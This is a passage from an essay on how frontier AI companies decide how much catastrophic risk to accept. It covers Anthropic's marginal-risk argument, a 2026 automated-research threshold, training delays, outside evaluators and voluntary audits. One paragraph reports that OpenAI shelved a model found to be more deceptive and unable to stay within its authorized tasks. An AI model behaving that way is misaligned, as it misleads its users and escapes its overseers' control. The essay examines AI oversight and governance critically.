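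The danger is harder to limit when companies compare themselves with each other. Anthropic allows itself to argue that its systems add little "marginal risk" to the danger that other companies' systems already create. Suppose five companies together create a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If any one stopped, the others would fill most of the gap, and the total would fall only to 9 percent. Each company can truthfully say that it adds just one percentage point. If that is enough to justify continuing, all five continue and the risk stays at 10 percent.

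Anthropic has set some conditions on using this argument. It must admit when the overall risk is high, describe what it has done to get governments to act, and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the board's members. In other cases, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. These conditions make the argument harder to use carelessly, but they don't set a level of total risk at which the company could no longer use it.

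### How the rules worked in 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic reached the most serious threshold in its policy, the automation of AI research. One way to meet this threshold is for AI to help double the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it.

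The timing was disputed. METR, an outside evaluator with access to the company's private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the 2 that the policy requires, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the threshold hadn't been crossed. If a tiny difference in an uncertain estimate decides whether a rule applies, the people who make the estimate have a lot of power over the rule.

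Reaching the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its promise to delay would apply only if it also had a clear lead or its rivals were better protected. At the threshold, it plans to keep comprehensive records of its AI development, search them for signs of misconduct by people or AI systems, test its models' alignment systematically, and attempt ambitious security research.

Three weeks later Anthropic slowed down anyway. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks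 a speed limit* that more than 100 employees moved to safety work and that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial".

The six-week delay counts against the idea that the company would accept any danger to get ahead, but it was a weak test because the company gave up little. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. Six weeks also hardly reduces the value of an achievement that people would remember for centuries, so even a convinced Cosmist could agree to the delay if it improved the odds.

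OpenAI has also held back a model. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. In November, OpenAI wrote in an account of how it manages frontier risk that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Shelving a product that was nearly ready is better evidence of caution than a promise. But a deceptive assistant that oversteps its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to hold it back even without any concern about extinction.

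Both companies have also given outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and METR staff have since begun working there. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organizations in November. Both companies can remove confidential information from what the evaluators publish. The evaluators could notice a danger the company had missed, or a risk assessment that was too optimistic because the staff who wrote it wanted to go ahead. They cannot stop a release, but ignoring a public objection from someone who had seen the evidence would embarrass the company.

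The US government has started to make such checks more uniform. On December 3 the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and an auditor can only check a company against some standard. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it follows its policy. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass such a review every year while taking a risk that most people would find outrageous.

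The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in June that the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". That is a good principle, but until a government sets a limit, each company will keep deciding for itself how much risk to accept.

### Whether achievement enters the calculation

In these rules, the companies never claim that the greatness of building transformative AI can justify risking everyone's lives. Anthropic mentions benefits to the world and its own ability to do safety research and influence policy. Competition explains why the companies loosen their promises when rivals are close, and uncertainty is enough to explain why they don't publish a number for the risk they will accept, so a company whose staff didn't care about achievement could have written the same rules.

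Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that he is gambling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He opposes stopping because authoritarian states might build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he thinks people can build it safely. He writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe people couldn't build it safely, "we would stop".

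Amodei is right that the risk isn't fixed, but a company still needs a limit. A good pilot makes a flight safer, but the airline still has to decide in what weather its pilots may take off. Some risk remains after a company has done everything it can to make a model safe, and someone has to decide whether that risk is small enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he doesn't say how small they would have to be.

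A wish for glory could still influence the decision without appearing in the rules. When nobody puts figures on the risks or the benefits, that wish can lead people to overrate the benefits in the way Hsee's work suggests, while the Risk Report mentions only medicine and science.

Anthropic has promised to delay if careful rivals have better protections, though it might then lose the chance to build transformative AI first. Like the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a careful rival, this could test whether a company would give up that achievement to reduce risk. Someone who wanted the achievement would be tempted to conclude that the rivals' protections weren't better, and the policy leaves that comparison to Anthropic's own "best efforts".

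Outsiders could also learn something from a published number about how much the company values success, but only if the company said what it assumed about its rivals. Suppose it would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction even if every other developer had verifiably stopped and waiting would make the project safer. It would have to place a very high value on having the technology soon, and people could ask whether it wanted to help patients or to win glory. If it would accept 2 percent only because a rival would otherwise take the same risk next month, outsiders would learn almost nothing about how much it valued success.
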